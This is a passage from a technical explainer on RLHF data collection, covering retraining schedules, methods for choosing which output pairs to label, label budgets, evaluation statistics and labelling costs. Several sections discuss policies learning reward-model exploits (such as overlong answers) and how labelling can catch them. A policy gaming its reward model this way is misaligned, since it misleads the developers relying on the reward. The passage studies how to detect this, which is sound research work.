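Online training is possible only if labels come back quickly. If every request for labels took a day, whatever its size, then over the 2,800 batches in the first table the periodic schedule would spend a week waiting and the online schedule would spend more than seven years. If each batch came back in ten minutes, the online schedule would wait 19 days in total, which is feasible but needs labellers on call around the clock.

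Developers could keep training the policy while they wait for labels, but the labels would then describe an older policy. At Llama 2's speed of 330 seconds per iteration, a policy makes about 260 updates in a day, as many as in an entire run. Labels that arrive a day late would therefore describe the previous round's policy, and the online schedule would have become a less orderly iterated one. Developers can choose between the two schedules by counting the policy updates between sampling an output and receiving its label. If the policy barely changes in that time, online updates can work. Otherwise, rounds are the better choice.

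Retraining in rounds also makes errors easier to find, because the policy stays fixed while people test it. If the new version is worse, they can return to the previous one. Ziegler and colleagues had trouble debugging their fully online system, which is a reason to start with rounds even when labels arrive fast enough for online training.

Within a round, how far the policy has moved is a better guide to when to retrain than a fixed schedule. Developers can stop before the KL at which quality peaked in the last run and collect labels there. Nie and colleagues' cap on the reward model's win rate serves the same purpose without a KL estimate. The evidence on how far to optimize the policy in each round is mixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reports good results from training the policy until it stopped improving against each reward model, which seems to contradict the lesson of version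 12. However, its policies had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and its KL penalty kept each one close to the previous round's policy, so they may not have moved far before they stopped improving.

Labelling and training can overlap. Developers can send out samples for labelling from a version of the policy saved halfway through training, so that the labels are ready when the run ends. Those labels will be slightly out of date, but much less so than labels on the starting model's outputs.

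The number of rounds needs a limit too. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, gains shrank after three rounds for most methods. The compute needed to train each reward model on all the labels so far grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A deployed product may still need refreshes indefinitely, because its users and their requests change even if the policy has settled.

Teams that can't get human labels quickly enough even for short rounds can use a model judge between batches, or update the reward model without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reweights the old labels to resemble the current policy's outputs, and repeats this only after many policy updates because repeating it after each one would take too much compute. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model once for every two policy updates, using comparisons between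 the new policy's outputs and the previous policy's. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes using the reward model's own scores to update it during policy training. All three allow more frequent updates, but none adds new information about what people prefer, so teams still need new human labels.

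## Choosing which outputs to send for labelling

A policy can generate millions of outputs between refreshes, but labellers can compare only a small share of them, so developers have to choose which pairs to send. The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random from the current policy's outputs. A more complex rule is worth the extra effort only if each label improves the reward model more than a label on a random pair would.

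### Random pairs

To draw a random pair, the policy generates one output for a prompt, then resamples until it generates a different one. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call this passive exploration and describe it as standard practice. Random pairs reflect what the policy normally generates, so they also give a fair test of the reward model's accuracy, whereas pairs chosen for being hard would make any reward model look less accurate than it is.

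The two outputs in a comparison have to differ in a way that matters to people. If a policy gives the same answer to a prompt 90% of the time, at least 81% of independently drawn pairs will be identical, and redrawing may only produce a reworded version of the same answer. RLHF can make this worse, because it concentrates probability on high-scoring outputs.

Developers can get more variety by raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. At a temperature of 2, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up with 0.67 and 0.33. Asghari and colleagues used the five-token sampling described in the previous section to get variety when collecting labels, but always took the most likely token when testing the policy. With too much variety, the labels cover text that the policy would rarely write in use.

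Both outputs in a labelled pair can come from the current policy, or one can come from another model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that either choice can waste labels. They study algorithms that favour uncertain outputs by training the policy on the highest rewards that the labels allow, measured against a fixed baseline policy.

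In the first example, both outputs come from the current policy. A prompt has three possible answers, one better than the other two, and the baseline policy mostly writes the good one. If the first pair contains only the two worse answers, its label gives no information about the good one. The algorithm then treats the worse answers as far better than the good one, almost stops writing the good one, and keeps comparing the two worse answers. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets lighter.

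When one output in every pair comes from a fixed reference policy, the comparisons can become too easy. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes an answer scoring 0 points, and the current policy has to choose between answers scoring 8 and 6. People would prefer the 8-point answer to the reference answer 99.97% of the time and the 6-point answer 99.75% of the time, so hundreds of labels could show no difference between them. If people compared the two answers directly, they would choose the 8-point answer 88% of the time.

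Li and Yan propose drawing one output from the current policy and the other from the previous one, so that the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. Their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and they ran no experiments. Meta similarly draws the two outputs in a pair from different recent models. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, prove guarantees for comparing all the policies so far with a fixed baseline, but they have to assume that the baseline's outputs differ enough from every other policy's in the features that determine reward.

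### Including the highest-scoring outputs

Labelling random pairs is a slow way to find a new exploit. Suppose that 1% of the policy's answers in the answer-length example run to 600 words. Only 2% of random pairs would contain one. If the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the developers always sent the highest-scoring one, labellers would see a 600-word answer on 15% of prompts. Policy training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the highest-scoring answers also indicate what the policy will write more often as training continues.

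The other output in the pair should arguably be an ordinary one, because two top scorers may share the same exploit.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a softer rule called Boltzmann exploration. The language model writes 100 outputs, and the rule picks two of them with probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is an output's score and τ is a constant. The lower τ is, the more strongly the rule favours high scores. When τ is 0.5, an output that scores one point higher than another is about seven times as likely to be picked. Low values of τ worked best, and none of the other rules they tried did better unless it used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

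They also tried a separate τ for each output, which allows a top scorer to face a nearly random opponent, and saw no improvement. That result doesn't support the argument for an ordinary opponent, but the experiment optimized only weakly against the reward model. Instead of training the language model, they generated 100 outputs and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This moves the output distribution by at most about 3.6 nats, far less than in Anthropic's runs.

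### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may predict that people will choose output A over output B 50% of the time because people are evenly split, or because it has learned too little about such outputs to predict which one people prefer. The second case is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels reduce. If people are evenly split, more labels only confirm that.

A single reward model would give the same 50% in both cases. Several models can distinguish them, because their predictions differ mainly where the labels don't determine the answer. Training many complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train several "heads" instead. Each head is a small network that turns a shared language model's internal representation of an output into a score.

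This example again uses answer length, with three heads and invented numbers. The labels so far cover only answers of 100 and 200 words. Beyond 200 words, head 1's reward continues in a straight line, head 2's levels off, and head 3's falls. Developers have the budget for one more label, which they can use to compare a 200-word answer with either a 210-word or a 600-word one. The table shows each head's probability that people will choose the longer answer.

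| | 210 words against 200 | 600 words against 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 52% | 98% |
| Head 2 | 51% | 60% |
| Head 3 | 48% | 25% |
| Average | 50% | 61% |
| Variance of the votes | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.0003 | 0.089 |
| Expected information gain | 0.0006 nats | 0.22 nats |

The variance of the probabilities is the average squared distance from their mean. For the 600-word pair it is

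((0.98 − 0.61)² + (0.60 − 0.61)² + (0.25 − 0.61)²) / 3 ≈ 0.089

which is about 300 times the figure for the other pair. The developers should therefore label the 600-word pair. In the toy example, people choose the 200-word answer 88% of the time. If they do so here, the label contradicts head 1 most strongly. Under the update rule described in the previous section, the size of each head's correction is one minus the probability it gave to the observed choice. That is 0.98 for head 1, 0.60 for head 2 and 0.25 for head 3.

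The vote count, by contrast, can't separate the two pairs. In both, two heads predict that people will choose the longer answer and one predicts the opposite. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the variance of the votes as p(1 − p), where p is the share of heads that favour one output. This variance ignores how confident the heads are, so a 51% prediction counts as much as a 98% one.

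The paper also describes expected information gain, which is how much the answer to a question should reveal about the reward model's parameters. For several heads, it is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is, and for two outcomes it is at most 0.69 nats. In the 210-word pair, both terms are close to 0.69 because the heads agree that the choice is very unpredictable, so the gain is almost zero. In the 600-word pair, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and the separate predictions average 0.44, so the gain is 0.22 when calculated before rounding.

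### Earlier rules: votes and Thompson sampling

Choosing pairs by disagreement goes back to the start of modern RLHF. In their 2017 work on robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the labels. They drew many pairs of video clips, had each predictor choose the better clip in each pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a "crude approximation" and found that it hurt performance in some tasks. They wrote that they would ideally choose each question by the expected value of the information in its answer, but left that to future work.

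In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which of a language model's outputs to label. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate outputs per prompt, and each rule chose two of them. A simulated labeller built on the larger Gemini Pro picked the one it preferred, and a reward model with ten heads learned from these preferences. The labeller was noisy. If it judged the same pair twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average, which is roughly how often two people would agree if they came from a group split 75 to 25.

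One of the rules, infomax, picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across heads, as in the worked example. Another, double Thompson sampling, picks a head at random and takes the output that head scores highest. It then picks heads at random until one scores a different output highest, and sends both outputs for labelling. If 30 tries don't produce a different output, it picks the second one at random.

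Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax chooses comparisons that don't help to find good outputs. If all the heads give two outputs low scores but rank them differently, infomax may still send the pair for labelling. Double Thompson sampling won't, because no head ranks either output first. Double Thompson sampling also has an advantage for catching exploits, because if only one head overrates a pattern, the output that head scores highest may still reach the labellers.

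Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. But the language model that wrote the outputs stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how the selection rules compare when the policy is changing.

### Sixteen outputs and a hundred heads

In the last of the four arms in their 2026 experiment, Asghari and colleagues used the variance rule with a policy that keeps training. They took the online schedule described in the previous section and changed how it picks pairs. Each prompt goes through four steps:

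1. The policy writes 16 outputs.
2. Each of 100 heads scores all 16.
3. For each of the 120 possible pairs, each head's two scores give a choice probability under the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The algorithm computes the variance of the 100 probabilities for each pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulated labeller.

Each head's score adds the scores of two small networks to that of a shared main head, which also serves as the ordinary reward model. One small network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. Each of the 100 heads has its own pair. On outputs like the labelled ones, the trained networks can learn to cancel their fixed partners, so the heads' scores converge. On unfamiliar outputs, the random parts remain and the scores differ. Every label trains all 100 trainable networks, but only the main head's update changes the language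 model underneath.

Asghari and colleagues give an example with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. Among the available pairs, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest. The reward model still had its initial parameters and had seen no labels, so the variance came only from the random weights and measured how differently the language model represented the two outputs. Early in training, the rule may therefore work mostly by avoiding near-duplicates, and information about people's preferences affects the choice only as labels arrive.

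With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy reached the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from online updating, so a fairer test of selection is to compare it with online training on randomly chosen pairs. Selection did better in that comparison too, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for how many labels it saved.

Even a comparison with random pairs can't show why selection helps. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) calls a random draw of the same size the minimum control for testing disagreement-based selection, and proposes a stricter control that matches the initial scores of the selected examples. Without the stricter control, an experiment can't distinguish the benefit of disagreement from the benefit of harder examples. The paper's own pilot has only the random control. An arm that simply picked the two most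 dissimilar outputs would be a useful addition to Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's win rate w after n labels, with a and b as fitted constants. They then projected that their algorithm would reach with 1 million labels what offline RLHF would reach with 1 billion. The offline experiment used 200,000 labels, so its curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many.

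Small errors in the fit have a large effect over that distance. Under the fitted formula, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. A saving of 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at 1 million implies a power of about 1.2. If the true power were 0.5, the saving at 1 million would be about 70 times. All of the choices were also simulated using the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, and people may not follow that formula so closely.

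The variance rule lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024 but won in 2026. One likely reason is that the 2024 candidates always came from the same untrained policy, so there were always poor outputs to ask about. A policy in training writes fewer poor outputs, so questions about its current outputs are more likely to concern good ones. The 2026 reward model also had ten times as many heads and trained the language model underneath them. But Asghari and colleagues didn't test double Thompson sampling in the 2026 setup, so it might still be the better rule.

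### Errors that all the heads share

Disagreement between heads can't reveal a mistake they all make. If all three heads in the worked example had fitted the same straight line, the variance for the 600-word pair would have been zero, and the rule would have selected a different pair for labelling.

This is a serious weakness when labelling is meant to catch exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrate the same outputs, and Asghari and colleagues' heads share more than pretraining, because they all take their input from a single language model. The fixed random networks create some disagreement about unfamiliar outputs, but they can't help if the language model represents an exploit much as it represents good writing.

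Developers can protect against this by including other pairs in each batch. Random pairs show how accurate the reward model is on ordinary outputs. Pairs that compare the highest-scoring output with a random one test the patterns that policy training is about to reinforce, whether or not the heads agree about them. The studies of selection rules don't settle how much of the batch each kind should make up.

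### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

Asghari and colleagues requested one label for every prompt and listed the choice of prompts as future work. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) choose prompts with an algorithm that requests real labels only when the heads disagree and uses the reward model to label the rest.

For each prompt, the policy writes 20 outputs and every head votes for its favourite. The algorithm then computes the vote entropy

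−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of heads that vote for output j. With ten heads, the result is 0 if all of them choose the same output, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.3 if each chooses a different one. A threshold then divides each batch of prompts into a high group and a low group. The algorithm sets the threshold afresh for every batch, at the point that best separates the two groups, so developers don't have to guess a cut-off in advance.

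Prompts in the high group go to the labeller, each with two outputs. The first is the one that a randomly chosen head scores highest, and the second is the one whose score difference from the first varies most across the heads. This combines the two earlier rules, because the first output has some chance of being the best and its comparison with the second is still uncertain.

For prompts in the low group, the label comes from the heads' average prediction on the pair where that prediction is most confident. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward model trains only on the real ones. Singhal and colleagues warn that training the reward model on its own labels would gradually corrupt its uncertainty estimates.

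The algorithm is also meant to avoid labelling pairs on which people are evenly split, so it drops any pair for which the average entropy of the heads' separate predictions exceeds 0.6. A single prediction exceeds that cut-off when its probability is between about 29% and 71%. In the worked example, the filter would remove the 210-word pair, at 0.69, and keep the 600-word pair, at 0.44. However, heads with no useful information about a new kind of output may also give probabilities close to 50%, and the filter would then discard a pair worth labelling.

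Singhal and colleagues tested AERO on Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, using a reward model as the labeller. For the same number of real labels, AERO usually achieved higher win rates than three other online methods. Its advantage was smallest over SEA, an earlier method that also uses several heads to choose pairs. AERO's policy also trains on prompts labelled by its own reward model, so it gets more training data per real label than a method that uses only real labels. They also ran an 8-billion-parameter model with one random seed, which they present only as a check on scaling.

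AERO is more exposed to shared errors than a rule that chooses only pairs. If all the heads in the answer-length example had fitted a straight line, they would all vote for the 600-word answer. The vote entropy would be zero, so AERO would not send the prompt to a labeller. Instead, the reward model would label the 600-word answer as better, with high confidence, and the policy would train on that label.

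### The case for simple sampling

There is also a theoretical argument that targeting uncertainty is unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an online algorithm that adds no bonus for uncertain outputs to its reward estimate. In each round, the algorithm compares one output from the current policy with one from the reference policy, refits the reward estimate to all the labels, and computes the best policy for that estimate under a KL penalty.

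They measure success by regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best possible one over T rounds, and prove that it grows only in proportion to log T. Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9, while √T, the rate in earlier work on general preference models, is 100. For the Bradley–Terry model, the result matches the rate of earlier methods that do add a bonus.

The proof works because the KL penalty already makes the policy explore. In the notation used earlier, the best policy for a reward estimate r is

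π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the reference policy and λ is the penalty's weight. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no output can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, or less than e^(−1/λ) times as likely. When λ is 1, the limits are 2.7 and 0.37. Whatever mistakes the reward estimate contains, the policy keeps writing every kind of output that the reference policy writes, and so labellers keep seeing them.

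With the light penalties used in practice, this protection almost disappears. Li and Yan report that λ values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for OpenAI's InstructGPT. At 0.02, the upper limit is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to restrict anything. The same factor multiplies Wu and colleagues' regret bound, so that bound isn't useful at λ = 0.02 either.

They also assume that the true reward function is among those considered, and that the algorithm finds the exact best-fitting reward function and the exact best policy in every round. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for neural networks trained on preference labels.

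The limit on rewards matters too. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, people choose the best possible output over the worst only 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. No comparison has a nearly certain outcome, so every label carries some information. Li and Yan's result doesn't contradict this one, because in their example of wasted labels the rewards span several points and the reference answer loses nearly every time.

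Wu and colleagues' experiments used six possible answers and a small linear reward model of dimension 5 × 5, with λ = 1. Regret grew at a similar rate with and without a bonus, but was slightly higher without one. The theorem is about how regret grows over time, and two rules can have the same growth rate even if one needs ten times as many labels. It therefore doesn't conflict with the savings that Asghari and colleagues measured, and it gives little help in deciding whether selection is worth the effort. It does give some support for simple sampling when the KL penalty is heavy.

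### Selection without a reward model

Teams that train the policy directly with DPO can still choose which outputs to label, even though they have no separate reward model whose uncertainty they can measure. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the latest version of the policy writes several pairs of outputs for each prompt, and a selection rule picks a batch of pairs for people to label. The policy then takes a DPO training step on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

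Another method ranks pairs by a Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides an average return by how much the return varies. Here the return is the change a label would make to the policy, so the method favours pairs whose labels would change the policy substantially whichever output people chose.

A rule that ranks pairs one at a time can fill a batch with versions of the same question. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists several methods that adapt D-optimal design, a statistical technique for designing experiments. These methods choose a set of comparisons together to reduce overall uncertainty about the model's parameters, so a second copy of a question adds less than the first. One of them also accounts for differences in the labellers' expertise. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm partly avoids repetition because it never labels the same prompt twice.

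According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active selection, which includes several methods for DPO, achieved savings of two to five times on a much narrower range of prompts than theirs. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online algorithm that uses a reward model.

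## Setting the label budget

Choosing pairs carefully makes each label more useful, but developers still have to decide how many labels to buy and how to divide them among rounds, prompts and tests. Published budgets are a rough starting point. The largest budget for human labels is about 2,000 times the smallest, partly because judging a chatbot's answer is much harder than judging a two-second video clip.

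### What earlier projects bought

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) continued the summarization work of Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously and trained their labellers more closely.

| Work | Year | Comparisons | Who compared what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | People, video clips | Historical |
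| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 5,000 per style task, 60,000 per summarization task | People, sets of four texts | Historical |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | People, summaries | Historical |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 162,000, of which 22,000 online | People, chatbot replies | Historical |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Over 1.4 million | People, chatbot replies | Historical |
| Wolf and colleagues | 2025 | 4,000 (1,000 in each of four rounds) | Gold reward model | Recent simulation |
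| Asghari and colleagues | 2026 | Up to 200,000 | Gold reward model | Recent simulation |

The two recent rows show how many labels researchers needed for an experiment in which labels were free, so they are a poor guide to how many human labels a developer should buy.

The rows also count different things. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers picked the best of four outputs, so they read each prompt once and judged more text. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's annotators compared replies at every turn of conversations that averaged 3.8 turns, so 10,000 comparisons would come from about 2,600 conversations. About 82% of the comparisons were general English and 7% were coding. A 10,000-label round with that mix would contain roughly 700 coding comparisons, which may be too few to correct an exploit that appears only in code.

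Developers may not train the reward model on every label they buy. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use alignment data, notes that Bai and colleagues left out ties and comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, counting them as half a vote for each clip, and dropped only the pairs that people couldn't compare. They found that the reward model learned a lot from ties, provided there weren't too many.

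### What a label buys

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. The first doubling takes 8,000 more labels, while a doubling from 64,000 would take 64,000 more for the same gain. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and needed no additional labels.

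Those figures are for more labels of the same kind. Labels on newer outputs can improve accuracy much more. In Meta's character-chat project, less than a month of new labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the October batch from 57% to 72%. At 1.1 points per doubling, that gain would take 13 or 14 doublings. The comparison is rough because the two projects had different tasks, but it suggests that when a reward model is stale, a small fresh batch is a better use of the label budget than a large addition to the old data.

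A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with 60,000 labels against policies trained with fewer, using 1,024 articles per comparison and a majority vote of three labellers on each. The 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one on 62% of news articles but only 40% of Reddit posts. Against the 15,000-label policy, it won on 79% of Reddit posts but only 47% of news articles. The standard error from sampling articles is about 1.6 points, so the choice of articles can't explain a result as low as 40%. Ziegler and colleagues suspected noise, and they name randomness between training runs as the largest source of variance, which they lacked the resources to measure.

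### More labels or a better way to collect them

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports small gains from adding policy-training prompts, which need no preference labels. Researchers sometimes wrongly cite the paper as evidence that extra labels barely help. Asghari and colleagues, for example, cite it for "insignificant performance gains" from much more preference data.

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, scaled up one part of a fixed pipeline at a time, mostly with 9-billion-parameter policies. As a policy trained on the more than 200,000 prompts they had collected, its proxy reward rose steadily, but its scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, with one method of selecting policy-training data,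 raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

Hou and colleagues found that their reward model kept improving as they gave it more training data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions and tested how well the model picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. They either kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set upwards. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is much less noisy than a human preference, so the result doesn't show how long adding preference labels would keep helping.

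Asghari and colleagues held the task fixed and changed how they collected labels, which produced the tenfold saving described in the previous section. They fitted a curve with two constants to each method's win rate. The constant a is the number of labels at which the policy matches the starting model, and b controls how fast its remaining losses shrink as labels accumulate. If a better method changed only a, it would save the same proportion of labels at every budget. Their projected saving instead grows from 10 times to 1,000 times, which requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the better method. The tenfold saving was measured in simulation, but the change in b is extrapolated.

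A team whose offline pipeline has stopped improving would probably gain more from using its next 20,000 labels on fresh policy outputs than from adding them to the old dataset. A label budget copied from an offline project may be several times what an online project needs.

### Dividing the budget

Both of OpenAI's early schedules put more labels near the start of training. In their robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, then let the labelling rate fall as training went on. They wanted a good reward model from the start but also enough later labels to keep up with the policy. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the number of labels before the nth training episode:

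l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels before training starts, N is the total and T is the total number of episodes. With 40,000 labels, 10,000 of them up front, the four quarters of training would receive about 13,100, 9,400, 5,600 and 1,900 labels.

Neither team compared its schedule with one that used equal batches. The batches for *Llama 2* generally grew over time because Meta hired more annotators and they worked faster. Equal batches are a reasonable default for training in rounds, with a larger first batch if the first reward model would otherwise be too weak to train against. A very small last batch is risky because users get the last policy.

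The next choice is whether to label many prompts or collect many labels per prompt. Hou and colleagues compared these options using two series of training sets. For example, they could reach 55,000 labelled solutions with 5 solutions for each of the 11,000 questions or 40 for each of an eighth of the questions. Among sets of equal size, those with more questions consistently produced better reward models.

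Asking several people to label the same pair is also usually a poor use of training labels. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better output 70% of the time. A majority vote of three picks it 78% of the time, which gives about 0.25 bits of information, where 1 bit would settle which output is better. Three single labels on different pairs give 0.12 bits each, or 0.36 in total, and cover three prompts instead of one.

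A team still needs some repeat labels to measure disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of their questions, which used about 10,000 of their 60,000 labels on repeats.

The last share is for evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of their Reddit posts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes Anthropic's public dialogue data as having over 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples per task, which is also about 5%. Ziegler and colleagues used fresh comparisons twice, first to measure the current policy's win rate and then as training data. This is sound for the win rate, which has already been measured, but those comparisons can no longer test any reward model trained on them.

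### A worked example with 40,000 comparisons

For example, a budget of 40,000 comparisons split equally over four rounds gives 10,000 per round. In each round, 9,500 comparisons train the reward model. The other 500, each on a different prompt, compare the new policy with the previous one and are never used for training.

Suppose people prefer the new policy's output in 275 of the 500 comparisons, or 55%. The standard error is

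√(0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%. The new policy is probably better, but the improvement could be tiny.

The reserve is also small enough to miss real improvements. If the true win rate is 55%, a test on 500 comparisons will come out clearly above 50% only about 61% of the time. The table shows the improvements that larger reserves would detect.

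| Evaluation comparisons | Lowest measured win rate clearly above 50% | True win rate detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54.4% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| 2,000 | 52.2% | 53.1% |

Detecting a true 55% win rate 80% of the time takes about 800 comparisons.

Comparing two rounds' win rates is harder still. Suppose developers measure every policy against the starting model, using 500 labels each time, and the win rate is 60% after round two and 64% after round three. Both figures have sampling error, so their difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The 4-point gap could easily be chance, and it would have to exceed about 6 points to be convincing. Comparing the two policies directly is more efficient. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, win rates of 60% and 64% imply that the newer policy would beat the older one about 54% of the time. The gap to detect is still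 about 4 points, now measured from 50%, but the standard error is 2.2 points and the test uses 500 labels instead of 1,000.

A larger reserve lowers the reward model's accuracy only slightly. Based on Stiennon and colleagues' measurements, training on 38,000 labels instead of 40,000 lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Raising the reserve to 2,000 per round would leave 32,000 for training and lower accuracy by about 0.35 points. In this example, 500 per round is too few, and 1,000 would be better.

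Later rounds need larger label reserves because improvements tend to shrink. Halving the gap between the true win rate and 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. In *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply over the 14 batches as the models improved.

The standard error reflects only the random variation in prompts and individual votes. If Ziegler and colleagues are right about the variation between training runs, repeating a round with a different random seed could move the win rate by more than 2.2 points. A test on 500 comparisons can show that this policy is better than the last one, but not that the change in method caused the improvement.

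### Noise and disagreement

If labellers make random mistakes at a rate e, a true win rate p shows up as

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If labellers make mistakes 10% of the time, a true win rate of 55% looks like 54%. To get the same certainty as with error-free labels, developers need 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, where e is the error rate. That is 1.2 times as many at a 5% error rate, 1.6 times at 10% and 2.8 times at 20%. In the example, detecting a true 55% win rate at a 10% error rate would take about 1,200 comparisons instead of 800.

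The measured effect of human error on Atari is close to this. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer error-free simulated ones, so people had to supply about 1.7 times as many for the same result. They thought inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling speed might also have contributed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found mistake rates of 5–10%, which made little difference in most games but did serious damage in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

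More accurate labelling can therefore replace many extra labels. By the same formula, 40,000 labels with 10% mistakes are worth about 71,000 with 20%. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

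Labellers may disagree because their tastes differ, not because they made mistakes. A team that treats an even split in tastes as error will buy labels it doesn't need. Repeat labels show which pairs divide people, but the team has to read those pairs to tell whether the labellers were careless or had different tastes.

A larger reward model may also learn the noise in the labels. Hou and colleagues found that policies trained with their 32-billion-parameter reward model were better at reasoning than those trained with the 9-billion one, but did worse on a test of general preferences. They suggest the larger model had overfitted this noise.

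### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 comparisons of video clips, which took about five hours to label. At the US minimum wage, that labor comes to $36, or 0.7 cents per comparison. The computing for one run cost about $25.

Comparing text is much slower. Stiennon and colleagues say their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours for roughly 65,000 comparisons, each one took between two and five minutes. At the minimum wage Christiano and colleagues used, a comparison would cost about 22 to 56 cents, and the 40,000 in the example would cost $9,000 to $22,000. At $30 an hour, a more plausible rate for careful or specialist work, the same labels would cost $37,000 to $93,000. These figures leave out the labelling company's fee and the researchers' time, which Stiennon and colleagues call significant. Model judges are much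 cheaper per label, and the next section covers when they can replace people.

On the same assumptions, buying extra labels to increase the reserve from 500 to 1,000 comparisons per round, instead of taking them from the training set, would cost $450 to $1,100 in total at the minimum wage.

Extra rounds cost money even when the number of labels stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy once, so four rounds that each restart from the supervised model would take about 1,280 GPU-days. Christiano and colleagues' one-GPU machine cost about $23 per day in 2017. At that price, the four rounds would cost about $30,000, more than the labels would cost at the minimum wage. Hardware and prices have changed a great deal since then, so a team should redo this calculation with its own figures before dividing a fixed label budget into more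 rounds.

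## Choosing who labels: people, model judges or both

Preference labels can come from paid labellers, a product's users, or a model judge, which is a language model that reads the outputs and picks the better one. Model judges are attractive for repeated rounds because human labellers have to start again on new outputs when the policy changes. At the reading speeds estimated in the previous section, 40,000 human comparisons take roughly 1,200 to 3,100 hours and cost $9,000 to $22,000 at the US minimum wage.

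In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google estimated in 2023 that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At that rate the 40,000 comparisons would cost at most $900 to $2,200. A model judge can also run around the clock and return labels in minutes, so developers can refresh the reward model as often as their computing budget allows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists faster experimentation as another motive.

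### Getting labels from a judge

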